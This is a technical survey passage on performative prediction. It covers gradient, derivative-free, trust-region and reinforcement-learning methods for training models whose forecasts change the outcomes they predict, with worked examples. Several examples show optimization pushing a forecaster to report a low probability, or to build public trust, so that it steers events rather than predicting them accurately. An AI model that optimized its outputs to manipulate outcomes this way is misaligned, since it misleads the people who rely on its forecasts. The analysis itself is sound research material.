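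Comparing forecasts on both sides of the current one reduces the error from curvature. In the bank-run example, the slope at the accurate forecast of 10% is 0.4. Comparing forecasts of 10% and 20% gives an estimate of 0.58, while comparing 0% and 20% gives 0.385. A smaller δ reduces the remaining curvature error but amplifies the sampling noise. Hamaguchi and colleagues shrink δ slowly as the batches grow, in proportion to the batch size to the power −1/6.

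Their convergence proof drops several of PerfGD's conditions. It covers models with many parameters and requires neither a convex performative risk nor a lower limit on the gradient. It also allows many families of distributions, including normal, Poisson and binary data. The developer must still know which family the data come from, and that family's parameters must change smoothly as the model changes. Under these conditions, the number of samples needed to bring the typical gradient down to size ε grows as n^2.5/ε⁵, so halving ε takes 32 times as much data. Without convexity, a small gradient does not guarantee that the model is near the global optimum.

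Hamaguchi and colleagues also propose a cyclic version that needs fewer batches. It measures every slope once at the start, then remeasures one parameter's slope at a time, at regular intervals, and reuses the old values for the others. An update that remeasures a slope needs three batches, while an ordinary update needs one. This version has no convergence proof.

### Four simulated tests

Hamaguchi and colleagues compared both versions with five other methods on four simulated problems, running each method ten times. They tuned the step sizes, batch sizes and perturbations for the methods that used them. The plug-in method assumed normally distributed data with a linearly shifting mean in all four problems.

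In the first problem, this assumption was correct. The data were normally distributed, with a mean that moved linearly with the five model parameters, and the loss was squared error. The plug-in method was the fastest because it could recover the whole response from its exploratory samples, and the cyclic version was second.

The second problem was built to have no direct term at the starting point, (0, 0). The model has two parameters, x and y, both between −1 and 1. The loss is z + y²/2, and the mean of z is x + 0.5y + x². The direct term's x component is zero everywhere and its y component equals y, so both are zero at the starting point. The influence term there is 1 in x and 0.5 in y.

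Repeated gradient descent and PerfGD both stayed near the starting point. PerfGD's first updates use only the direct term, so the model did not move and the history had no differences from which to estimate a slope. The perturbed deployments supplied those differences, and both new versions approached the optimum at (−0.5, −0.5).

The plug-in method left the starting point but stalled at a poor solution, and the formulas show why. If the exploratory models are spread symmetrically over the square, the x² in the mean does not affect the fitted slopes, which are 1 for x and 0.5 for y. The fitted model therefore implies that lowering x always reduces the risk, which leads the method to (−1, −0.5). The true performative risk there is −0.125, compared with 0 at the start and −0.375 at the optimum. A method that used only measured losses also came close to the optimum and finished slightly ahead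 of the cyclic version.

The third problem was to set prices for ten goods between 0 and 5, with demand following Poisson distributions whose means fell by 2 for each unit increase in price. All prices started at 5. The direct term again never pushes a price down, so repeated gradient descent cannot leave the starting point. For a good with a baseline demand of 12.5, the middle of the simulated range, a price of 5 earns 12.5 on average, while the best price of about 3.1 earns 19.5. PerfGD as Izzo and colleagues wrote it would face the same obstacle as in the second problem, because its first updates would leave every price at 5.

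Both new versions quickly approached the best prices. The cyclic version's advantage over the method based on measured losses was not statistically significant, but its advantage over the plug-in method was. The plug-in method's weaker result is surprising, since mean demand was linear in price and revenue depends only on the mean. Sampling error in the 100 fitted slopes is a likely explanation.

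The fourth problem was a spam filter with nine features and an intercept. Spammers shifted their messages away from whatever the filter penalized, while other senders did not react. The new versions again approached the optimum quickly.

These results support deliberate perturbation when the ordinary gradient gives no useful direction, but they come from problems with at most ten parameters. The new method also used the correct family of distributions in each problem, and perturbation does not correct a wrong one. Hamaguchi and colleagues warn that their gradient estimates become unreliable when deployment changes the data only slightly, because the difference between two perturbed versions is then mostly noise.

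## Derivative-free methods

The methods in the previous section all assume a form for the response, such as a family of distributions or a rule for how each data point moves. Derivative-free methods need only losses. The developer deploys slightly altered versions of a model, records the loss of each version, and moves the parameters towards the versions that did better. Each loss comes from outcomes that followed that version's deployment, so it already includes the version's influence on them.

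### One deployment, one loss

The *one-point estimator* estimates the gradient from a single altered version of the model. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan introduced it in 2005 for problems where the learner sees only one loss per attempt. For a model with d parameters θ, an update has four steps.

1. The training program draws a random direction u, a vector of length 1.
2. The developer deploys the model with parameters θ + δu, where δ is a small number.
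3. An outcome arrives, and the program computes the deployed version's loss.
4. The program multiplies this loss by (d/δ)u and moves θ a small step the opposite way.

The loss in step 3 has an average of PR(θ + δu), the performative risk of the deployed version. For small δ, this is close to PR(θ) + δ u·∇PR(θ), so the average estimate is close to

(d/δ) PR(θ) E[u] + d E[u uᵀ] ∇PR(θ) = ∇PR(θ).

The first term vanishes because u and −u are equally likely. In the second, E[u uᵀ] is the identity matrix divided by d, which cancels the factor d. The result is the full gradient, including both the direct and influence terms, although the program never computed either term or modeled the response.

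In the worked example, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, the forecast is the only parameter, so u is either +1 or −1. With a current forecast of 1/3 and δ = 0.1, the developer publishes either 0.433 or 0.233. The expected losses are 0.2376 and 0.2109. Multiplying these by 10 and −10 respectively and averaging the results gives 0.133, the correct gradient. An estimate from a single outcome is much noisier. It is −5.88, −0.54, 1.88 or 3.21, depending on the published forecast and the outcome, and its standard deviation is 2.86, about 21 times the average.

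### REINFORCE with noise on the parameters

These four values are those of the two-report REINFORCE example multiplied by −20, and the resemblance is not a coincidence. Suppose a policy draws a whole parameter vector from a bell curve centred on θ, with standard deviation δ in every direction. The drawn vector is θ + δu, where u now follows a standard normal distribution. The gradient of the log-probability of this draw with respect to θ is u/δ. REINFORCE multiplies the loss by that gradient, which gives

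ℓ(z; θ + δu) u/δ.

This is the one-point estimator with normally distributed directions. (The factor d disappears because a standard normal vector has an average squared length of d instead of 1.) The estimator is therefore REINFORCE with the model itself as the sampled "output". *Evolution strategies* use the same calculation. These training methods perturb a network's parameters, score each perturbed copy and move towards the copies with better scores.

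Adding noise to the parameters instead of the outputs lets the method work with deterministic models, provided that the developer varies the model between deployments. The drawback is that the noise then covers d parameters instead of a single published number.

### Two deployments

The *two-point estimator* compares two versions on opposite sides of the current model:

(d/2δ) × [loss of θ + δu − loss of θ − δu] × u.

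With δ = 0.1, the symmetric difference of the expected losses around 1/3 is (0.2376 − 0.2109)/0.2 = 0.133. The performative risk in the worked example is quadratic, so the symmetric difference gives its exact derivative for any δ.

In ordinary optimization, a program can evaluate both versions on the same random data point, so most of the noise cancels. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, explain that this fails when the data depend on the model, because each deployment produces its own draw. Their bound on the estimator's mean square contains a term proportional to d²/δ², so the noise grows as the two versions get closer.

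Scoring both forecasts on the same recorded outcome would avoid that noise, but it would also remove the influence term, as happens when a program re-scores old questions. For Brier loss, the estimate would be exactly 2(p − Y), which is the regression update.

Lee and Zrnic (2026) likewise note in *Partially Performative Prediction* that no person can receive both versions. They suggest splitting the population in half and deploying one version to each half. That works for separate patients or borrowers, but not for a public forecast of a single event, where the developer has to publish the two forecasts on different occasions.

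### Choosing the size of the perturbation

As in Hamaguchi and colleagues' method, a large δ adds error from curvature and a small δ amplifies sampling noise. In the bank-run example, the gradient of the performative risk at the accurate forecast of 10% is 0.320. The table gives the two-point estimate around that forecast.

| δ | Forecasts published | Estimate with unlimited data | Standard error, 1,000 outcomes per forecast | Standard error, 100,000 outcomes per forecast |
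|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 and 20% | 0.269 | 0.055 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 5% and 15% | 0.307 | 0.108 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 9% and 11% | 0.319 | 0.537 | 0.054 |

With 1,000 outcomes per forecast, the widest spacing is the most accurate, despite its bias. With 100,000, the middle spacing is best. In general, if the curvature of the performative risk changes smoothly, the bias is proportional to δ² and the standard error to 1/(δ√N) for N outcomes. Keeping the two in balance as N grows means shrinking δ in proportion to N^(−1/6). The error then falls in proportion to N^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many outcomes. If the curvature can change abruptly, the bias may be proportional to δ, in which case halving the error takes sixteen times as many.

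### Reducing the noise

The one-point estimator is noisy partly because it multiplies the whole loss by a random direction, even though only differences between losses carry information. *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Hikima and Takeda, 2024) subtracts a constant c from the loss first. This is REINFORCE's baseline applied to parameters, and it leaves the average estimate unchanged for the same reason. One term in the paper's bound on the estimator's mean square is proportional to the squared difference between c and the current model's performative risk. In the worked example, setting c to 0.222 lowers the standard deviation from 2.86 to 1.78.

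Estimating c from new deployments would use up data, so Hikima and Takeda reuse old outcomes. They compute the current model's loss on data from recent deployments and average the results, giving more weight to large batches and to models close to the current one. Because the old outcomes reflect earlier models, c is slightly wrong, but an error in a baseline adds only noise, not bias. The old outcomes also predate the current perturbation, so this baseline doesn't cancel the influence term, whereas GRPO's group mean does when several forecasts share an outcome.

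For this method, they prove that the number of losses needed to find a point with a gradient of size ε grows at most as d^4.5/ε⁶. An earlier analysis of the estimator without c gave a bound of d²/ε⁶ times the sixth power of the largest possible loss. The new bound is therefore better for the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit. For the Brier loss, which never exceeds 1, the older bound grows more slowly with d. In simulated retail problems built on real data, the new methods found solutions with lower losses than earlier derivative-free methods did.

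The follow-up *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (Hikima and Takeda, 2025) removes the trade-off by averaging two-point estimates over several random directions before each update. The bound falls to d²/ε⁶ without any limit on the loss, or d²/ε⁵ if the curvature changes smoothly. The exponents of ε follow from the error rates above, because gradient descent needs about 1/ε² updates and an estimate with error ε needs about 1/ε⁴ losses in the first case and 1/ε³ in the second. Changing one parameter at a time gives higher bounds of d³/ε⁶ and d^2.5/ε⁵. It also did worse than random directions in simulations of product pricing and of applicants who adapt to a classifier.

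For cases where only one version can be live at a time, Liu and colleagues subtract the previous deployment's loss from the current one. In the worked example, this gives a standard deviation of 2.52, lower than the plain one-point estimator's but higher than with a well-chosen c, because the previous loss is a single noisy outcome. The subtraction needs no extra data, and they combine it with a different optimization scheme to reach d²/ε^4.5 when the curvature changes smoothly. Their main theorem also covers performative risks with kinks, but not those with jumps. Kinks can arise when people react only to forecasts above some threshold.

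*Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-Order Methods via Exponentially-Shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (Wang, Chakraborty and Shanbhag, 2026) perturbs each of the d parameters in turn by a random amount drawn from a special distribution, so that the estimator's mean square grows with d rather than d². This reduces the number of updates but not the total number of loss evaluations, because each estimate now requires 2d evaluations. When the data distribution is unknown, the paper also assumes that two nearby models incur nearly equal losses on paired draws. Independent outcomes violate this assumption, because two events can turn out differently even after the same forecast.

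### Ruling out models without deploying them

Gradient methods can stop at a local optimum, and their exploratory deployments may incur high losses. Bandit methods address both problems. In a bandit problem, a learner observes only the result of the option it chose, and its losses count while it learns. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the loss it would have incurred by always choosing the best option.

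Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, exploit the fact that the developer knows the loss function, even though the response is unknown. From outcomes collected under one published forecast p₀, the developer can compute the decoupled risk of every other forecast p. For Brier loss, it differs from the performative risk by

PR(p) − DPR(p₀, p) = (f(p) − f(p₀))(1 − 2p).

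If the slope of f is at most k in absolute value, this gap is at most k|p − p₀||1 − 2p|. Each deployment therefore gives a lower bound on the loss of every forecast, including unpublished ones.

Suppose that in the worked example the developer knows only that the slope is at most 0.4. The developer publishes 1/3 and finds that the event then happens a third of the time and that the loss is 0.222. The formula implies that every forecast above 0.407 must have a higher loss. Among the remaining forecasts, the lowest loss possible is 0.2, at a forecast of 0. The developer publishes 0, finds that its loss is 0.2, and can now rule out all other forecasts, having found the performatively optimal one in two deployments. A method that treats the loss as a black box and assumes only that it changes gradually could not have excluded any unpublished forecast after the first deployment.

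This example is unusually favourable because it uses exact event probabilities and a limit on the slope that equals the true slope. With a looser limit of 0.5, forecasts between 0 and 0.2 would still be possible after both deployments. With real data, the developer must also allow for sampling error. The algorithm in the 2022 paper "zooms", trying models more densely in regions that still look promising. Hikima and Takeda note that such searches can find a global optimum, but that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters. These searches therefore suit a forecaster with a few adjustable settings, but not a neural network.

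### Measuring only the response

A gradient method can also use the known loss. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) proposes one such method, Performative Trust-Region Optimization (PTRO). Each iteration has four steps.

1. The developer deploys the current model and collects a batch of data. On this batch, the program can compute the loss of any nearby model, which supplies the direct part without further deployments.
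2. For each parameter, the developer deploys a version with that parameter raised by δ and collects another batch. The program computes the *current* model's loss on the new batch. The change in this loss, divided by δ, estimates the influence term for that parameter.
3. The program predicts the performative risk of nearby models by adding the estimated influence to their loss on current data. It chooses the model with the lowest prediction within a set distance, the *trust region*.
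4. The developer deploys the chosen model and compares the observed improvement with the prediction. If the improvement is large enough relative to the prediction, the developer keeps the new model. Otherwise the old model stays and the trust region shrinks. After a successful step, the region grows if the estimated gradient is large relative to the region's size and shrinks if it is not.

At a forecast of 1/3 in the worked example, the current loss is 0.2222. If the developer publishes 0.433 instead, the event's probability rises to 0.373, and a forecast of 1/3 would have a loss of 0.2356 on the resulting outcomes. The influence term is this increase in loss divided by the 0.1 change in the published forecast, which gives 0.133. The predicted loss after a step s is then 0.2222 + s² + 0.133s, which is lowest at a forecast of 0.267. PTRO predicts an improvement of 0.0044, and the actual improvement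 is 0.0080. The prediction is too low here because it leaves out how influence changes with the forecast. In other cases this omission makes the prediction too high, and the test in step 4 then rejects the step.

Du and colleagues prove that, with high probability, PTRO finds a point with a gradient of size ε in about 1/ε² iterations. Each iteration requires d + 2 deployments and about d³/ε⁴ samples. The total of d³/ε⁶ samples matches Hikima and Takeda's bound for changing one parameter at a time and exceeds their bound for random directions. The proof assumes that the risk and the response change smoothly and that the losses aren't too variable, but it doesn't assume a family of distributions.

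They tested PTRO on two real datasets, one on credit risk and one on income, with simulated reactions to the model. They gave every method the same total number of samples and compared the size of the final gradients. When everyone reacted in the same linear way, PerfGD and Miller and colleagues' two-stage method beat PTRO, because their assumptions were correct. When two groups reacted in opposite directions, PTRO had the smallest final gradient on both datasets, whether the reactions were linear or nonlinear. The two-stage method finished the linear two-group test with a larger gradient than it started with. It fits a single linear shift, which averages the two opposite movements into a response that neither group shows.

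Two derivative-free methods made some progress on the mixed populations but did worse than PTRO. One, guided zeroth-order optimization, favours random directions close to the direct gradient. In these tests nearly all of the full gradient came from influence, and the direct gradient was almost perpendicular to the full gradient, so the guidance was nearly useless. The other, DFO(λ), is designed for people who adjust gradually. It repeats one perturbation over several deployments and gives later losses more weight. Du and colleagues attribute its erratic results to the noise of one-point estimates, but this explanation is doubtful because they also report using a two-point estimate.

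A further test varied the share of people who followed a second reaction rule. PTRO's final gradient stayed near 0.01 throughout. PerfGD and the two-stage method did well when almost everyone followed one rule but often failed when the population was more mixed. Hamaguchi and colleagues' method was more stable but needed more samples than PTRO. PTRO's performance depended more on how strongly people differed than on the number of reaction types.

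The ablations test PTRO's two main components separately on a simulated problem with 100 parameters. A version that estimated the whole gradient from differences in loss was less efficient and ended with a larger gradient, because noise then affected the direct term as well. When the size of the trust region was fixed, a small region slowed early progress and a large one left a larger final gradient. The acceptance test helped little unless the region's size could change, since rejecting a bad step does not make the next one shorter.

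PTRO needed a lot of data even in simulation. In the sensitivity tests on 100 parameters, it reached a gradient of 0.1 after an average of 10 to 18 deployments, depending on the settings. That count must leave out the perturbed versions, because each iteration makes 102 deployments. At 10,000 samples per deployment, that is about a million samples per iteration. Du and colleagues suggest that the method could need less data if people respond to only a few features of the model, or if the program reuses data from earlier deployments with similar parameters. They also warn that a trial deployment can affect people even if the method later rejects it.

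### When other causes also move the outcomes

So far, the response has stayed the same throughout training. Lee and Zrnic study what happens when the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. In round t, the data come from a mixture,

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where P_t is a distribution that the model cannot affect and α_t is its share. For a single event, the response becomes f_t(p) = (1 − α_t) f(p) + α_t q_t, where q_t is a probability set by outside causes.

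The best forecast then changes over time. With the worked example's response and an outside share of one half, the performatively optimal forecast is 0.083 when q_t is 0.1 and 0.5 when q_t is 0.6. Lee and Zrnic therefore compare the learner with the best model for each round and add up the excess losses, a total they call the performative optimality regret. Their bounds depend on the *path length*, the total distance that the optimum moves.

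If the performative risk is convex in every round, regret after T rounds is at most of the order of

- d√T × (1 + path length) for the two-point estimator
- √d T^(3/4) × (1 + path length) for the one-point estimator with a single outcome per round.

For a short path, halving the average excess loss takes four times as many rounds with two points and sixteen times as many with one. But the two-point bound assumes that the learner observes the exact performative risk of both versions, so this comparison overstates the advantage of using two points. If the optimum moves by a fixed distance every round, the path length grows in proportion to T and neither bound is useful. Under strong convexity, the bounds improve for a fixed optimum, but movement late in training raises them more than early movement does, because the algorithms' steps shrink over time.

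Outside causes can also make optimization easier, because they dilute the model's influence and so help keep the performative risk convex. In the earlier non-convex example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the slope falls to 0.5 or less and the risk becomes convex if outside causes make up at least one sixth of the mixture. Lee and Zrnic find a similar benefit for repeated refitting, which tolerates a stronger response when the outside share is larger. Their main experiments, on credit data with simulated reactions, test only such retraining methods. In these experiments, a larger outside share lowered regret when the outside distribution was fixed and raised it when that distribution changed at random every round.

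Drift affects the estimators differently if the developer deploys versions one after another. The one-point and two-point estimators multiply each loss by a direction with a random sign, so an outside change adds noise that averages out. PTRO always compares the current model with a later version whose parameter is higher, so its estimate of the response can include an outside trend. In the worked example, if outside causes raise the event's probability by 0.02 between the two batches, the estimated influence term at 1/3 rises from 0.133 to 0.2. Deploying the versions at the same time to random parts of the population would remove this error if each part has its own outcomes.

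## What each method costs and which influence it catches

REINFORCE, explicit performative gradients and derivative-free methods all measure influence by comparing outcomes that followed different forecasts. They differ in what makes the forecasts vary and in what the developer must supply. The table compares them for a model with d parameters. The calculations in this section are original, except for results credited to named papers.

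| | REINFORCE on sampled forecasts | Explicit performative gradient | Derivative-free method |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must know | The log-probability of each sampled forecast | The loss function and the form of the response | Only losses (PTRO also needs the loss function) |
| What varies | The published forecast | The parameters, through ordinary training steps or deliberate changes | The parameters, through deliberate changes |
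| Deployments per update | One | One if the method reuses earlier deployments; 2d + 1 if it measures every slope afresh | One or two per random direction; d + 2 for PTRO |
| Growth of noise with d, at the same spread of forecasts | None | In proportion to d if the method measures a slope for each parameter | In proportion to d |
| Main sources of bias | Reactions to the policy as a whole; outcomes shared between forecasts | A wrong form for the response; curvature between deployments | Curvature between deployments; outcomes that arrive before people have adjusted |
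| Reactions to the policy as a whole | Missed | Included if the response model covers them and deployments last long enough | Included if deployments last long enough |

### The same estimate from two reports

In the smallest case, all three methods do the same arithmetic. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p again, the gradient at a forecast of 1/3 is 0.133. The forecaster publishes 0.233 for half of N separate events and 0.433 for the other half. Let l be the fraction of events that happen after the lower forecast, and h the fraction after the higher one.

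- The two-point estimator subtracts the average loss after the lower report from the average loss after the higher one and divides by 0.2. This gives 2/3 + (2/3)h − (8/3)l.
- REINFORCE treats the reports as samples from a policy with mean 1/3 and standard deviation 0.1. It multiplies each loss by −10 after the lower report and by +10 after the higher one, then averages. The result is the same expression. A constant baseline cancels because the two reports are equally frequent.
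- An explicit method estimates the slope of f as (h − l)/0.2 and the event's probability at 1/3 as (h + l)/2. The direct term is then 2/3 − (h + l) and the influence term is (h − l)/0.6. Their sum is again the same expression.

The variance of this estimate is about 3.16/N. Distinguishing the gradient from zero at two standard errors therefore takes about 700 outcomes, and reducing the standard error to 10% of the gradient takes about 17,800, or 25 times as many.

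The choice of forecasts to publish affects the cost more than the choice of method does, as these variations show.

| Data | Outcomes for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|
| 0.233 and 0.433 in equal numbers, any of the three methods | 17,800 |
| The same reports drawn at random, REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.224 | 17,800 |
| The same reports drawn at random, REINFORCE without a baseline | 46,000 |
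| 0.133 and 0.533 in equal numbers | 7,200 |
| 0.233, 1/3 and 0.433 in equal numbers, with the direct term estimated only at 1/3 | 35,700 |
| 1/3 and 0.433 in equal numbers, with the direct term estimated only at 1/3 | 100,000 |

The baseline matters when the forecaster draws its reports at random, because one report may then come up more often than the other. The last two rows follow the sampling plans of Hamaguchi and colleagues and of PTRO, Du and colleagues' trust-region method. PTRO's plan needs more samples here because it changes the forecast in only one direction, so its two forecasts are half as far apart as in the other plan. The wider spacing adds no bias because the performative risk is quadratic.

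### Why the costs separate in large models

Suppose a model computes its average forecast μ = h(θ) from d parameters and then adds noise with standard deviation σ before publishing. With a baseline c, the REINFORCE estimate is

(loss − c) × (p − μ)/σ² × ∇h(θ).

Only the first two factors are noisy, and their product is a single number. The third factor is how each parameter changes the forecast, which backpropagation computes exactly. The method therefore has to estimate only one slope from the outcomes, however many parameters the model has.

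A derivative-free method instead changes all d parameters at random and multiplies the loss by those changes. To a first approximation, only changes along ∇h affect the forecast. If the changes give the same spread of forecasts as before, the noise along ∇h matches REINFORCE's. Each of the other d − 1 directions adds the same amount of noise and no information, so the total variance is about d times as large. For a model with 100 parameters, the method would need about two million outcomes to match an estimate that REINFORCE gets from about 20,000.

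Two-point estimates from random directions need many deployments, even when each deployment yields many outcomes. If the developer could observe the expected loss exactly, an estimate from K random directions would still have a relative error of about √((d − 1)/K), where d is the number of parameters. With 100 parameters, a 10% error takes about 9,900 pairs of deployments. Changing one parameter at a time would take 100 pairs in that noiseless case. REINFORCE gets its variation from a single deployment, because one policy publishes different forecasts for different events.

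These counts are for an accurate estimate of the whole gradient. Training can work with much noisier updates, since errors partly average out over many small steps. REINFORCE loses some of its advantage when a language model samples a long chain of reasoning before its forecast, because the gradient of the log-probability is then a sum over all the sampled tokens, and the noise grows with the length of the text.

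An explicit method can avoid the factor d as well. If people react only to the published number, the developer can fit the event's probability as a function of that number and let backpropagation do the rest:

[2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)] × ∇h(θ).

This requires an estimate of f for every kind of question the model answers. REINFORCE needs no such estimate, but it needs enough published forecasts on similar questions to distinguish differences in loss from noise.

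Published bounds also grow with model size, though they describe worst cases and depend heavily on their assumptions. Hamaguchi and colleagues compare methods on normally distributed data with a fixed variance and a polynomial loss. For a gradient of size ε, they give PerfGD a bound proportional to d^1.5/ε⁴ but warn that PerfGD may fail altogether. Their own method has the same bounds as the best derivative-free method, so knowing the family of distributions does not improve the proven rate.

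For a model with a single parameter, Du and colleagues give a much worse bound for PerfGD of about 1/ε⁴ iterations with 1/ε¹⁰ samples each. They take it from the original proof, which requires estimating the mean to within ε⁵ to reach a gradient of ε. Halving ε multiplies the total data by 16 under the earlier bound and by about 16,400 under this one. Neither bound predicts how much data a particular forecaster would need.

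### Reactions to the forecaster as a whole

REINFORCE's efficiency depends on the assumption that people respond only to the released forecast, but they may also respond to the forecaster's general behaviour. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank whose approval rate gradually changes the average credit score of the population it lends to. A new lending rule moves that average far more than a single approval does. An algorithm that compares approved and rejected applicants under the same rule learns almost nothing about this effect, because both groups come from the same population.

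For a forecaster, suppose the event's probability is

0.2 + 0.2p + 0.2m,

where p is the published forecast and m is the forecaster's usual report, the mean of its policy. Half of the response comes from people who read today's number, and half from people who act on what they have come to expect. If the forecaster always publishes its usual report, then p = m and the probability is 0.2 + 0.4p, as in the worked example. The three kinds of training now lead to three different forecasts:

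- Regression follows only the direct term, 1.2p − 0.4, and settles at 1/3.
- REINFORCE compares forecasts made under one policy. All of them share the same m, so it measures a slope of 0.2 instead of 0.4. Its average gradient is (1.2p − 0.4) + 0.2(1 − 2p) = 0.8p − 0.2, and it settles at 1/4.
- The full gradient also includes the 0.2(1 − 2p) that comes from m. It equals 0.4p, and the optimum is 0.

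This calculation assumes sampling noise small enough to keep nearly all forecasts between 0 and 1. The expected loss is 0.222 for regression, 0.2125 for REINFORCE and 0.2 for a forecast of 0, so REINFORCE achieves a little under half of the reduction that influence makes possible. A derivative-free method would reach the forecast of 0 if m has time to change in each deployment. If the whole response ran through m, REINFORCE would measure no influence and settle at the same forecast as regression.

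Public trust works in a similar way. Suppose the event's probability is 1/3 + k(p − 1/3), where p is the forecast and k measures how much people trust the forecaster. The lowest achievable loss is 0.220 at k = 0.2, with a forecast of 0.278, and 0.200 at k = 0.4, with a forecast of 0. As trust grows, the probability responds more strongly to the forecast, and REINFORCE will train the forecaster to lower its forecasts. But if training scores each forecast only on its own event, the updates do not reward earning trust that would make later forecasts more influential.

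That last limit depends on how the training program assigns credit. Suppose readers learn m from the forecasts, and each new forecast moves their expectation 5% of the way towards it. Raising one forecast by ten percentage points then raises the probability of the next event by 0.1 points through m, and the effect shrinks slightly with each event after that. These effects add up to 2 points, which is the whole response to m. If the program credits each forecast with every later loss, REINFORCE includes the influence through m and moves towards 0.

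Including later losses makes each update noisier, because the forecast barely affected many of the later events. Discounting those losses reduces the noise but also removes some of the influence from the update. With a discount factor of 0.9 per event, the update includes 31% of the response to m, and the forecast settles at about 0.20. No way of assigning credit helps if readers learn the forecaster's habits from another source, such as a published evaluation of the model. Individual forecasts then have no effect on m, so their losses contain no information about it.

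### Environments that depend on the policy

Performative reinforcement learning studies this problem in general. A standard reinforcement learning problem consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. Actions can change later states, but the rules that determine rewards and transitions stay fixed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets those rules depend on the deployed policy. It defines stable and optimal policies in the same way as stable and optimal forecasts, with reward in place of loss.

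Their example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, action a pays 1/2 − εθ and action b pays 1/2 + εθ, for some small positive ε. The average reward is

1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ).

Always choosing *b* is stable and gives an average reward of 1/2. Choosing *a* one quarter of the time is optimal and gives 1/2 + ε/8. Occasionally choosing *a* raises the reward for *b*, even though *a* always gives less reward than *b*.

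An ordinary policy gradient moves θ in the wrong direction here. At the current θ, the reward for a is lower than the reward for b by 2εθ, so the updates lower θ until the policy always chooses b. The true derivative of the average reward is ε(1 − 4θ). With ε = 0.2 and θ = 0.1, the ordinary gradient is −0.04 and the true one is +0.12. More samples would make the estimate of the ordinary gradient more precise without correcting its sign. Deploying policies with θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.15 would show that raising θ helps, because their average rewards are 0.509 and 0.521.

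Mandal and colleagues prove that two procedures converge to a stable policy. After each deployment, the first solves the problem anew and the second takes one gradient step, both holding the environment fixed. The proof for full retraining requires a quadratic penalty on how often the policy visits each state and action, and this penalty may need a large weight. With one state, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of 0.01, the weight must exceed 2,400. If there are two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, the penalized policy then chooses each almost exactly half the time. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about where lightly penalized training ends up.

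*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about ordinary policy gradients. It studies games in which one shared function tracks how each agent's reward changes with its own policy. Each agent updates its policy from the value of its actions in the current environment, without a term for how the environment will respond. Two standard policy gradient algorithms get close to a stable equilibrium, with an error that depends on how strongly the environment responds. At a stable equilibrium, the most any agent could gain by changing its policy is proportional to the environment's sensitivity, so an agent loses little by ignoring the response when policies hardly affect the environment.

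### Adding the missing terms

Basu and colleagues derive the full policy gradient for such environments. In their formula, π is the policy, s and a are states and actions, P and r are the transition probabilities and rewards that the policy brings about, γ is the discount factor, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The gradient is the expected value of

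Σ over t of γᵗ [A (∇ log π(a | s) + ∇ log P(s′ | s, a)) + ∇r(s, a)].

REINFORCE uses the first gradient. The second accounts for the policy's effect on what happens next, and the third for its effect on rewards. In the forecasting example, the outcome takes the place of the next state s′. The second gradient contributes 0.2(1 − 2m), or 0.067 when the usual report m is 1/3. REINFORCE already measures 0.067 from the response to p, so the two add up to the full 0.133.

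The developer must know how P and r depend on the policy to compute the two added gradients. The resulting algorithm, PePG, is therefore an explicit method, and a wrong model of the response would bias it, as it would PerfGD. The paper works out the gradients exactly for cases where rewards are linear in the policy's parameters and transitions follow a known exponential formula. A developer who had to discover how public trust depends on a forecaster's behaviour would have no such formula.

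Basu and colleagues' convergence guarantee for PePG is also weaker than their summary, which says that the method converges to performatively optimal policies. Even in the most favourable case, their theorem allows a remaining gap of order 1/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between −R and R, every policy's value lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), so the allowed gap is of the same order as the whole range. They note that the gap vanishes if the policy's effect on the environment fades over time.

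PePG outperformed a retraining method that seeks a stable policy in the experiments, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. In a simulated grid, one agent proposes moves and a second agent, which responds to the first agent's policy, can override them. After 1,000 updates, PePG reached an average value of about 18, or 11 with a bonus for randomness, while the retraining method stayed near 0. The stated costs are at most 0.55 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, so the costs can total at most 5.5 in size, and a value of 18 must include something else.

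Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, seek the optimal policy without modeling how the environment responds to the policy deployed. Their algorithm deploys pairs of slightly different policies, estimates the value of each in the environment it creates, and forms a two-point estimate of the full gradient. The perturbations change action probabilities directly while keeping their sum in each state at one. The algorithm also keeps every action likely enough that a perturbation cannot make its probability negative.

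Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm converges to within ε of the optimum if a bonus for randomness is strong enough relative to the environment's sensitivity. This optimum maximizes reward plus the bonus, so it may differ from the policy with the highest reward. In a small simulation, the algorithm did better than repeated retraining, whether or not the score included the bonus.

The proof requires about 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor, each accurate to about ε². An evaluation that averages independent outcomes needs about 1/ε⁴ of them to be that accurate. The total is then about 1/ε⁸ outcomes, so halving ε takes 256 times as much data. The number of directions to explore is the number of states times one less than the number of actions. A forecaster that chooses a whole percentage from 1 to 99 for each of 1,000 kinds of question would have 98,000 directions.

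### How long a deployment must last

Comparing deployments shows how people react to a policy only if they have had time to react. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models users who adapt gradually, so each round's environment depends on both the current policy and the previous environment. If the learner keeps deploying the same policy, the environment converges. One of the paper's algorithms repeats each policy for several rounds before retraining, and another also combines the samples from those rounds, which reduces the data needed per round. Both are designed to find a stable policy, but waiting is useful for the same reason when the goal is an optimal policy.

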